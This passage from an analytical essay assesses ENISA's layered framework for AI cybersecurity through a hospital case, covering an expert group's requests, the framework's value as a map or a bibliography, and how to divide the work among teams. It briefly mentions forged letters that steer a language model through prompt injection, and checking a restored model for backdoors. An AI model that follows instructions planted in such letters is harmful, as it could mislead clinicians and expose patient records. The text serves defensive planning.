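In June 2025, the ENISA Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts, gave its opinion on the agency's work in *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025). The opinion doesn't represent ENISA's position or bind the agency. Meeting the group's requests would fill most of the gaps that the hospital found.

| Request | What it could give the hospital |
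|---|---|
| A practical guide to securing AI systems | Instructions in one place |
| A worksheet for small or inexperienced organisations | The minimum steps before it adopts an assistant |
| An open library of worked cases | A similar assistant, with its risks and controls |
| Baselines for each type of system, organisation and field of use | A minimum standard for language models in health care |
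| Metrics and benchmarks | A pass mark for the fake letters |
| Standard contract clauses | Terms that make the vendor prove its security |
| One grid of the security requirements in different laws | A check against the AI Act, the GDPR and NIS 2 together |
| Recovery protocols | Steps to restore a model and confirm that it contains no backdoor |

Much of this is what the framework was supposed to provide. The group doesn't mention it, although it cites ENISA's 2020 report on AI threats. Someone involved probably knew of the framework, since the ENISA official who supported the group, Apostolos Malatras, had edited the two sector studies released on the same day. An opinion paper doesn't have to cite everything, so the omission proves little. The requests are better evidence that the group didn't see the framework as a practical guide, because experts rarely ask for one if they think they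 already have it.

Beltrán Pardo and colleagues support the idea behind the layers. They write that AI systems share the security problems of other IT systems, and that weaknesses in the algorithms, such as prompt injection, also need special attention. They want separate baselines for each field of use, which resembles Layer III. Their list suggests that the group accepted the headings and wanted something more usable under them.

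### A map or a bibliography

The framework is most clearly useful at the hospital's first planning meeting. The security staff know about accounts and logs but may regard the model as the vendor's business. The data scientists know that a letter can steer the model but have never reviewed an account's permissions. The clinic staff know which referrals are urgent. With the framework's three headings on one page, each group can see that it has work to do, and that the hospital should secure its accounts and servers before it spends money on a scanner. Sorting the 29 controls in the X-ray study under the same headings makes them easier to assign too.

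A map of this kind also goes out of date more slowly than a list of controls. Prompt injection made the list of five threats incomplete, but the headings still cover it because it fits easily into Layer II. The links also remain useful. MITRE has kept ATLAS up to date since 2023, so a reader who follows the old reference finds new attacks.

The opposing view is that the framework is a bibliography in three parts. The hospital would have the same controls without the framework's headings, because it found almost all of them in other documents. Polemi and Praça also never assign a layer to a team, and the hospital itself came up with the division of labour at the planning meeting. Some links are dated or point to documents that have little to do with AI, so the framework needs editing even as a bibliography.

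The headings can also leave gaps between teams, as they could for the carmaker. Limiting the assistant's permissions requires a data scientist who understands the attack, a security officer who can change the account and a clinician who knows which records the assistant needs for a reply.

The bibliography view describes the published document better, but the three headings are still worth keeping. They take up one page of more than 40 and are easy for a hospital to use. The hospital could put them on the agenda of the first meeting, then work from ETSI's provisions, and make one person responsible for following a forged letter from the mailbox to the reply.
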